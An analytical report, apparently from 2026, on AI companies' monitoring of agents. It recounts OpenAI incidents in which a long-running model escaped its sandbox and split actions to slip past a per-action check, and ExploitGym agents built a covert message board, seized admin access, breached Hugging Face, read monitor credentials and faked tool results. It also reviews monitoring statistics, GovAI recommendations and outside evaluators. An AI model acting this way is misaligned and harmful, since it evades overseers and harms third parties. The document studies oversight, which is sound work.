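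In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, one of whom had worked on its commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that the three believe they were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's interests. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator. OpenAI said the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with speaking out. Outsiders can't settle the dispute from what either side has published. Even if OpenAI is right, reviewers who are unsure what they may tell an outside evaluator will probably tell it less.

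### The long-running model

OpenAI designed the March system for sessions that end. That year it also developed a model that could work on one problem for a very long time, and in May it announced that the model had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry, the Erdős unit distance conjecture. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes what happened when some employees began to use the model.

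Earlier models usually gave up and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case it was allowed to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, and spent about an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment to do so.

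OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other participants had already read it. Six later record-setting entries cite the model's method.

In another case the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When an automatic check blocked it, the model proceeded in steps that did not trigger the check. It told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was doing this to avoid the check. A person or monitor reading the whole trace would easily have seen the problem, but the check missed it because it approved or blocked one action at a time.

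OpenAI's pre-release tests had not revealed these problems. OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on the incidents, and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long runs. It also let users see more of what the model was doing, and added a monitor that follows the whole trace while the agent is working and can pause the session.

Reading a trace during the run matters more for longer runs. The March system already reviewed whole traces, but its 30-minute review window began only when a session ended. If an agent works for three days and breaks a rule in the first hour, a review 30 minutes after the session ends comes about 72 hours after the violation.

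Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of it, though OpenAI gives no percentage. The replays were imperfect because the model did not always repeat its actions and OpenAI could not recreate every environment exactly.

According to OpenAI, everything the safeguards missed was of low severity. In one missed case, the model explored other live computing environments without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that could have shut down every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. A security reviewer who graded these attempts by their intention or possible damage might rate them as more serious.

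OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of safeguards over the next several weeks. The pause is good evidence that the company will suspend use of a valuable model when monitoring finds a problem. It is weaker evidence of the monitors' independence, because OpenAI does not say who made the decision or whether the people who built the model objected.

### When the alert goes to the user

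The new monitor can stop a session and alert the user, who reviews what the agent has done and can let it continue if the alarm was false. At OpenAI, the user is an employee who wants the agent's help and may have helped build the agent.

Asking the user makes sense because she knows what she asked for and can often recognise a false alarm in seconds, while an outside reviewer would have to read the trace from the beginning. She is also likely to be available sooner. OpenAI's first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious and interrupted people unnecessarily, so sending every interruption to a separate team would have created a long queue.

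A researcher who decides whether her own agent should continue after a monitor pauses it has a stake in the decision. Suppose she starts an agent on Monday, and on Thursday the monitor pauses it because it seems to be looking for a way into a colleague's files. If she stops the run, she may lose three days of work. If she lets it continue and it does get in, the harm falls mainly on her colleague. Even if she is honest, this could lead her to decide that the agent probably had a good reason for what it did.

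The monitor can pause an agent without the user's consent, but the user can then resume it without anyone else's approval. OpenAI does not say whether a separate team sees these alerts or the users' decisions about them. If none does, the monitoring is independent only until the user resumes the agent.

One remedy would be to leave most decisions with the user but record each one and send it to Safety Oversight. The team could then look for users who always let the agent resume, much as the Financial Stability Board suggests that firms look for rubber-stamping. For a few kinds of alert, such as those triggered by an attempt to reach an outside system, OpenAI could require a second person to agree before the agent continues. That would sometimes leave an agent idle overnight, which seems a minor drawback when the harm would fall on someone else.

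After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI moved some of this authority away from users. Its technical report says that the most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and that they can end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI also extended the monitoring to training and testing, and aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools.

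### Why outsiders cannot judge the system

GovAI argues that outsiders cannot tell from the published figures how well OpenAI's or Anthropic's monitoring works. The criticism applies to monitoring done after an agent has acted, as in OpenAI's March system.

GovAI criticises OpenAI's comparison of its monitor with employees' own reports. If coding agents misbehaved in 100 sessions, employees might notice and report only the ten most obvious cases, while the monitor might flag those ten and 30 others. OpenAI could then truthfully say that its monitor had caught everything employees reported and more, even though the monitor had missed 60 cases.

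The number of reports matters too. Even if the reported cases were typical, a monitor that missed a quarter of such cases would still have about a 6% chance of catching ten out of ten. It would be very unlikely to catch 50 out of 50.

Anthropic publishes a different figure, the share of artificial attack traces that its monitors flag. But later filters can discard a flagged trace before a person sees it. GovAI therefore wants companies to measure the whole path from the agent's action to the reviewer's decision. The table compares GovAI's five recommendations with what OpenAI has disclosed.

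| GovAI's recommendation | What OpenAI has disclosed |
|---|---|
| Report the share of model outputs monitored, for each type of use | More than 99.9% of internal coding traffic, but no comparable figure for research |
| Report the share of artificial attacks that reach human review | A perfect score for the monitor in one sabotage test, which does not cover the later steps |
| Report the share of those attacks that reviewers escalate | No figure |
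| Report the time between an attack and its detection | Review within 30 minutes of the end of a session |
| Make artificial attacks resemble real ones | An admission that the sabotage test was easier than real use |

The last recommendation affects the value of the others. A company could report that 99% of planted attacks reached a reviewer, but the figure would mean little if every attack was crude. To follow the third recommendation, a company would have to mix planted traces into the ordinary queue without telling reviewers, who may read a case more carefully if they know it is a test.

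A company has good reason to keep the details of missed attacks private, because future models may learn from public text how to evade the monitor. Publishing the overall percentages carries much less risk, since they would tell an agent little about how to avoid detection.

### How many bad traces lead to action

An example with invented numbers shows why GovAI wants a figure for every stage. Suppose OpenAI's agents produce 1,000 bad traces. The system covers 99.9% of them, the AI monitor flags 80% of those, later filters keep 90% of the flagged traces, and human reviewers escalate 90% of what reaches them.

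| Stage | Share that passes | Bad traces left | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system covers the trace | 99.9% | 999 | 1 |
| The monitor flags it | 80% | 799 | 200 |
| The filters keep it | 90% | 719 | 80 |
| A reviewer escalates it | 90% | 647 | 72 |

Multiplying the four shares shows that somebody with authority hears of about 65% of bad traces. None of the shares looks alarming on its own, and a company that published only the coverage figure would seem to miss almost nothing.

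By the same calculation, raising coverage to 100% would catch one more bad trace in 1,000, while raising the monitor's detection rate from 80% to 90% would catch about 80 more. But if half of all bad traces came from research workloads that nobody monitored, the overall share caught would fall from 65% to about 32%. Extending the system to training and testing may therefore have helped more than any improvement to the monitor could have.

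Even the 65% covers only the cases that reach someone with the authority to act. JPMorgan's reviewers, for example, found faults in the London Whale model and asked for repairs, but nobody made them. A complete measure would also include the share of escalated cases that led to a change.

### The cost of false alarms

Setting the monitor to flag traces more readily would catch more bad ones, but it would also flag more harmless ones. If it wrongly flags 0.01% of 20 million traces, it produces 2,000 false alarms, or about 13 a day over five months. At half an hour each, they would take 1,000 hours to review, slightly more than one full-time reviewer could manage in that time. At a false alarm rate of 1%, there would be 200,000 false alarms, and OpenAI would need well over a hundred reviewers.

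Reviewers can easily miss real cases among false alarms. Suppose 200 of the 20 million traces are bad and the monitor flags 160 of them, along with the 2,000 harmless ones. Only about 7% of the flagged traces are then bad, and a reviewer who has just dismissed a dozen false alarms may dismiss the next trace too quickly.

This is why a company might add filters between the monitor and the reviewers. If a filter removes 90% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real cases, the reviewers receive 200 harmless traces and 144 bad ones. That is a manageable number, and about 42% of the traces they read are now bad. But the filter also discards 16 bad traces that the monitor had caught, so nobody reviews them.

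Whoever sets the filter decides how many such cases to miss in exchange for a shorter queue. A team that has to read the queue has a reason to filter out too many alerts, especially if employees also complain about interruptions. The planted test cases should therefore come from people who neither build the monitor nor read its alerts.

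## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Staff at OpenAI had seen agents misbehave as early as May, and the company's security responders had investigated them twice before the break-in. In August OpenAI published a technical report with enough dates to work out, for most of the warnings, what people could see and what they decided.

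The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have kept it away from the internet and other agents. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses for customers, because it wanted to know what the models could do without them. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part.

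### What staff saw in May

The problems began in training, before the test. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking for it on an internal server that supplied software packages. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as an unofficial message board. By 26 May, agents were also using it to get onto the internet, which OpenAI had tried to prevent.

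Around that time "an internal team" noticed an agent using the message board and several cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't say which team this was, whether it had built the agents, or whom it told. The researchers running the training could presumably have stopped it, but OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone asked them to. Agents kept exchanging messages through June.

### The alert of 27 June

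On 27 June a cybersecurity monitoring tool flagged something scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the server as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

They may have had an understandable reason, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack and an alert about hacking can look like a sign that the test is working. But the agents were attacking OpenAI's own server, which was not part of the test. A day earlier, the agents had also given themselves administrator access to that server. OpenAI reports that responders found evidence of this only in July.

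It is unclear who could have stopped the run that day. The word "advised" suggests that someone else had the final say, perhaps the researchers who ran the evaluation, though it may be loose wording. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) discusses this decision alongside the sighting in May. Within about a month, two groups of staff had separately learned that agents were leaving each other messages.

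### The outage and the restart

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use caused the server to go down. Responders investigated the next day and found an administrator account that no employee had created. They took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, and had a rebuilt version running about five and a half hours after they opened the incident. OpenAI reported the flaw to the company that makes the software on 6 July, and the cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

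The responders had the power to cut the agents off, and this time they did, but they dealt mainly with the server's weaknesses. The rebuild erased the message board, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as a side effect. The leaders responsible for the response did not know about the board or what it meant, even though other responders had found it eight days earlier.

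OpenAI does not say who approved the restart. Agents reached the internet again within a day of the restart, and by the end of 8 July they had a new message board.

### How OpenAI found out

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer to ask whether the attacker had reached any of OpenAI's data.

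OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, eight days after the intrusion began. Agents had triggered it by attacking OpenAI's own systems again, not by anything they did to Hugging Face. If they had stopped after 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face, whose investigators had found the name of OpenAI's server in their evidence.

Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used these credentials to interfere with the tool. Still, a monitoring team can hardly rely on a tool if the agents being monitored can obtain its credentials.

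On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that responders had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who compiled a timeline from OpenAI's talk at a security conference. OpenAI disclosed its responsibility the next day, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model.

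### How other accounts compare

Journalists had most of the July story before OpenAI published its report. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) gave the same dates for the intrusion as the report and said that OpenAI noticed only after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew of it. tbreak's *OpenAI's rogue agent exposed a dangerous monitoring gap*, which summarises Reuters' reporting, says that staff found evidence in internal logs on 18 or 19 July, close to OpenAI's date for the alert. The July coverage focused on slow detection because it lacked the warnings from May and June, which show that OpenAI's decisions also mattered.

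In September, a German researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, told Reuters that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May (*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses*, Claims Journal, 2026). OpenAI replied that its report had already disclosed the 13 May event, but the researchers thought the probing went beyond what OpenAI had described. Neither side found evidence that the probing led to a breach or was part of the July intrusion.

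Reuters also reported that agents had interfered with RubyGems, a public store of software packages. According to two people familiar with the matter, OpenAI's employees realised that its AI was responsible only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, found the activity. If so, OpenAI had a serious gap in its monitoring of its own agents.

The evaluator METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research also investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover the effectiveness of the company's safeguards or its own investigation, so OpenAI is still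 the only source for most of what its staff knew and decided.

The two reports differ on whether the agents' traces are reliable. The agents were trying to fool the test's automatic scorer, and some tried to falsify their own records. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. But Wijk and colleagues, the outside investigators, found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which agents had faked the results of some tool calls. These fakes were small, obvious tests, though the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. The two reports may mean different logs. A monitoring team would be wise to keep a second record that the agent can't alter.

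### Why nobody stopped the agents earlier

OpenAI might have failed because it monitored too little, because the people who received warnings lacked the context to understand them, or because nobody had the authority or the duty to stop the work. The evidence for each explanation varies by date.

| Moment | Too little coverage | Warnings without context | No standing or duty to act |
|---|---|---|---|
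| Sighting in late May | Weak, since a team saw the behaviour | Possible | Likely, since the leaders handling the July outage did not know |
| Decision of 27 June | Partial, since responders apparently missed the administrator access | Likely | Likely, since no known rule required a stop |
| Restart on 7 July | Partial | Strong | Unclear, since OpenAI does not say who approved it |
| Silence from 8 to 19 July | Strong | Weak, since OpenAI reports no alert in this period | Weak, for the same reason |

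Poor coverage explains the delay in July well. OpenAI did not run its AI monitors on these evaluations, which contained plenty for them to flag. One agent that found the message board reasoned, "This is wild, multi-agent coordination, clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not." Others saw that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway.

OpenAI would not have needed to read every trace, because the misbehaviour was common enough that a random sample would probably have included it. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If the number was 30,000, the 1,200 on the message board made up 4% of them, and a reviewer who checked 75 randomly chosen traces would have had about a 95% chance of picking at least one from that group. The reviewer would have needed an AI monitor's help, since many of the traces were millions of tokens long.

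The responders already had an alert and a fairly good description of its cause, so more coverage would not have changed the decision of 27 June unless it had also shown how far the agents had got.

Each group seems to have known only part of what had happened. One team had seen forbidden internet access in May, the responders in June had seen the message board, and those in July had seen the administrator account. Anyone who knew all three facts would have had good reason to think that the agents were the problem and that they would look for another way out of a repaired server. This supports having a monitoring team that can see across a whole fleet of agents. It is weaker support for making that team independent, because staff might have connected the same facts by using a shared incident log.

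Standing is the hardest of these to judge. The responders took the server down on 5 July and stopped the runs on 19 July, and OpenAI had been willing to suspend its long-running model when it misbehaved, so someone could evidently stop an agent once the case looked serious enough. There is better evidence that staff lacked a clear duty to do so. OpenAI admits to weaknesses in how it escalated early signs, and now promises clearer rules on when to escalate and who can stop a run.

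*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary published on the website LessWrong, is harsher. It argues that people who saw the signs decided not to halt the work or tell anyone above them. That fairly describes the result, but OpenAI has not published enough to show that the team in May deliberately kept quiet. The team may have told a manager who did nothing, or reported the behaviour as a fault in a training task.

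Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in. In early July OpenAI interrupted the agents, repaired the server and restarted the run after two days, and the agents escaped again almost at once. Stopping a run helps only if somebody uses the time to find out what the agents were doing and can refuse a restart until they know. OpenAI needed someone with authority over the restart at least as much as someone with authority to stop the run.

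The security responders do not appear to have built the agents or run the test. If that is right, a separate team saw the warning of 27 June and let the run continue. JPMorgan's model reviewers gave in to pressure from the traders, but nothing published so far suggests that researchers at OpenAI pressured the responders. The responders may have misjudged the warning, and a different reporting line wouldn't have helped with that.

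### Would OpenAI's usual safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI argues that the safeguards it uses for customers would have detected the incident. The evidence for this varies in strength.

OpenAI's filters for dangerous hacking would have flagged the agents' output as unsafe. But agents have to hack in ExploitGym, so the filters would presumably also have flagged agents that followed their instructions. That is why OpenAI had turned the filters off for the test.

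Customers' agents also run with standard instructions and software that encourage them to stay within bounds. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, these could make agents more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test. Even that reduction may not be enough in a run with tens of thousands of agents. A single agent started the main message board in July, and more than 50 others joined it within a few hours.

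The most relevant safeguard is "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky tool calls before the agent makes them and either blocks those it flags or asks the user to confirm them. OpenAI tried it on some of the recorded runs and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. A mass evaluation has no user to ask, so OpenAI would have had to let auto-review block actions by itself.

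OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly. But during its investigation OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour, so the claim probably partly reflects hindsight. The security team had already received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach. An earlier alert in July would have helped only if the people on call had reacted differently.

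### OpenAI's plan of action

OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For its stronger Astra models, the requirement covers every use with tools. OpenAI is also adding sensors and decoys to its research network and building a way to halt all evaluations of a given type at once.

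The company is adding a procedure for misbehaving models to its existing incident response plan. It will list the kinds of behaviour that staff must escalate, name the teams that must respond, and specify who may pause work, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. The draft list of triggers includes agents that coordinate across separate runs without permission. Such a rule would have required the responders on 27 June to escalate what they found, however normal it seemed for a hacking test.

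OpenAI's new rule requires responders to pause runs unless they can show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. On 19 July, if OpenAI had treated the tool's alert as severe and paged people immediately, they would have had to pause the runs by about 12:35, about two hours before the agents read the stored secrets at 14:43. On 27 June the rule might have achieved less, because the responders had an explanation for the alert and could have called it false. That depends largely on whether "false" means that nothing happened or that what happened was harmless.

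OpenAI is also working on a system that ends an evaluation if nobody answers the page, and eventually wants automatic shutdowns for severe cases. These changes would make it less dependent on one tired person's judgement at night. They would also interrupt some legitimate tests, and researchers may then press for a higher threshold for ending a test.

Under the plan, the research team shares the decision with safety and security, so no team independent of research makes it alone. OpenAI doesn't say whose view prevails if security wants to stop a run and research wants to finish it. It was still working out these decision rights when it published the plan.

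OpenAI did at least accept considerable disruption to its training. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

### Agents in a test and agents in use

These agents were not products, and they were tested under unusual conditions. OpenAI had deliberately weakened their safeguards, asked them to hack, and given many of them tasks that may be impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor, told Scientific American that the agent had not really run amok. On this view, it was pursuing the goal of its test much too far.

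The case therefore provides little evidence about how often released agents do such things. It may also make them seem harder to monitor than they are. If the kitchen appliance shop's refund agent began scanning the company's network, no one could mistake that for part of its job. The problem of scattered knowledge applies more readily to released agents, since in any company with several teams on call, each team can close its own alert without learning about the other alerts.

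A model can also stay hidden from outsiders because it is unreleased. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's incident reporting rules may not cover the research model that carried out most of the breach.

### The resignation of David Robinson

In October 2026 David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned after three and a half years at the company. He explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October, writing that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He called for the rigour of a nuclear power plant. A week later he repeated on American public radio that the "culture is broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI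 safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

Robinson mainly criticised OpenAI's habit of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's account of his essay, notes that he pointed to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

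The incident supports part of his criticism. To learn from mistakes, people have to recognise the small ones, and OpenAI had some in May and June. But OpenAI was never going to launch the research model, so a hurried launch schedule doesn't obviously explain why the run continued on 27 June. A culture in which people expect to fix problems as they come up might explain it better. Staff who think that way would repair the server and restart the agents, as staff did on 7 July.

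## Outside review of AI companies' monitoring

Most of what the public knows about the Hugging Face incident comes from OpenAI, which had good reason to present it favourably. An outsider who wants to check how an AI company monitors its agents can read what the company has published, which requires no permission but mostly reveals what the company has promised to do. The outsider can learn far more by examining the monitoring from inside the company, but only on terms the company accepts.

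### What the companies promise in writing

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study by researchers at the AI risk organisation SaferAI, assessed the safety frameworks of 12 AI developers by reading them. These frameworks are policies in which companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks.

The researchers scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. A framework that doesn't mention a criterion gets 0%, one that partly addresses it with few details gets 25%, and an exemplary one gets 100%. Firm commitments such as "we will" score higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider". One researcher scored governance, another scored everything else, and two more checked the results for consistency.

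The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance, which includes who makes decisions, who challenges them and who audits the company. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% in these areas. Its average of 34% was the highest overall score.

| Company | Overall | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
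| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% |

On independent oversight, the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Only Anthropic, which scored 75%, described a similar post in detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on involving internal audit. It is often unclear from the frameworks who makes the final decision on a risk and who can veto it.

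The researchers then combined the best scores that any company achieved on each criterion. A company that matched all of them would score 54% overall and 75% on governance. This makes it hard to argue that independent oversight is impractical for AI companies, since a competitor has already committed to much of it.

The scores cover only written promises, which companies sometimes break. For example, xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. A company could also get credit for promising an outside audit and then choose an auditor that isn't really independent. The researchers scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. G42 came third, but SaferAI helped write its framework, so that result deserves some caution.

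### METR's pilot assessment

METR, the non-profit evaluator that later helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, asked AI companies for access. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR staff assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw reasoning. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then published one report on all four companies in May.

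METR assessed whole companies instead of single models, in an exercise designed to be repeated periodically. Outside evaluators have usually tested a model shortly before its release, which would have missed the unreleased research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

METR's main question was whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means, motive and opportunity.

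On means, METR found that agents could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement and stealth. On motive, agents with hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that, outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

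An agent's opportunity to misbehave depends largely on how it is monitored. The most capable models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, so a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning on a hard problem is likely to detect what the agent is planning. The companies told METR that they had not intentionally trained this reasoning to look legible. METR found that the companies' monitoring systems had caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but that they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. A METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic found gaps in its monitoring, though METR judged that current models would find it very hard to exploit them.

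METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

The Hugging Face incident is a rough test of that conclusion. The agents were not quite a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had authorised the test they were working in. But they used a secret message board for weeks without the leaders who handled the July outage knowing, and they stopped once responders made a serious effort to end the runs. Both facts fit METR's assessment. The incident also shows how much harm agents can do before anyone seriously tries to stop them.

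### What METR gave up for access

METR had more editorial freedom than in its earlier work with AI companies, some of which had required it to submit reports for approval. None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report. But METR says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

Any company could leave silently before it had approved the use of its non-public information. If six companies had joined such an exercise and the two with the worst monitoring had left after reading their private reports, the public report would have covered only the other four. It could have been entirely accurate and still made the industry look safer than it was.

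The companies could also remove or anonymise their non-public information. METR noted a change in the report only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it admits was subjective. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without any note. METR also sent the companies a draft a week before publication, as a courtesy and not for approval, and made minor corrections and additions in response.

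The last limit, METR's dependence on good relations with the companies, is harder to address in a contract. METR says this dependence influenced the pilot's design and smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. METR still stands by its conclusions.

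Each of these concessions is understandable, because a company may refuse to take part next time if METR publishes a harsh claim about its monitoring that METR can't fully defend. But a reader can't tell how many such claims METR dropped or how much they would have mattered together. A similar problem arises when the shop's builder files one missing approval after another under minor issues, since each decision looks reasonable by itself.

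SaferAI could publish a ranking of 12 companies by name because it had no access that the companies could withdraw. METR had seen far more, but it tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety, so its finding that monitoring varied in quality is of limited use to a customer who wants to know which company's monitoring is poor.

### More access can mean more secrecy

METR's later reviews of Anthropic had different terms. In September, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5. A month later, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The review with the deepest access was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. A small METR team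 worked on it for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

| Review | What METR had to work with | What the company could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, four companies | Internal models, their raw reasoning and other non-public information | Remove or anonymise its own non-public information |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Access to the model for 10 working days, among other evidence | Review and edit the summary, which METR then signed off |
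| Misalignment section | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto the review or redact any part of it |
| Research acceleration | Internal performance, computing and staffing data, surveys and interviews | Redact any non-public information, though METR could say that it had |

Anthropic's formal rights were a poor predictor of how much it redacted. It could have vetoed the whole misalignment review, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. For the acceleration assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated reason, which is plausible, was to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

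The difference probably comes from how much METR had seen. The company has little to remove when a reviewer has read only one report, because the reviewer has learned few secrets. After 11 weeks with internal data, a reviewer will base the conclusions on material that competitors would want. Deeper access therefore makes the reviewer's judgement better informed but harder for anyone else to check.

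Secrecy also limits how many people within METR can check the work for mistakes. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Companies would be unlikely to share such material without these restrictions.

One remedy is to publish the disagreement. METR (2026) did this in May, when it expected Anthropic to revise a risk report that METR had already reviewed. It released its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on how the two reviews differed.

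### Whether METR is independent enough

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with staff from AI labs. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would bar many people with such ties from an audit. He also thinks METR has too few staff, and points out that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants METR.

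METR reports to nobody at Anthropic and accepts no money from AI companies, though it uses significant amounts of free computing from them. But it sees only what the companies agree to show it, and it can't pause an agent. Unlike a bank's model risk team, which can refuse to approve a model, METR can only publish its opinion and can't require anyone to act on it.

The social ties are a reason for suspicion, but METR has contradicted Anthropic in public since then. In its August risk report, Anthropic assessed the danger that its models could automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which a merely friendly reviewer would probably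 have left out.

A more independent reviewer would still face the scientific problem of how to measure risk. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies, because they rarely make structured safety claims that an outsider could prove false, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. JPMorgan's validators could have counted the days on which losses exceeded the model's figure. METR has no comparable count for rogue deployments, so readers have to rely on its judgement more than they would on an accountant's, which makes its independence more important.

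### Whether the follow-up has appeared

In May METR tentatively planned to run a similar process in late 2026. It had not published a second report on the four companies by 5 December. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists only two exercises, the pilot and an August to October exercise that covered only Anthropic.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since made separate arrangements with evaluators. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

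OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised in September. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research had already spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new vulnerabilities, which METR announced in October (METR, *Updates*).

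The same list includes no later review of Google or Meta, whose frameworks scored only 12% and 15% on governance. So evaluators seem to be learning more about the two companies that already had stronger written commitments. A joint exercise at least applied the same process to all four companies.

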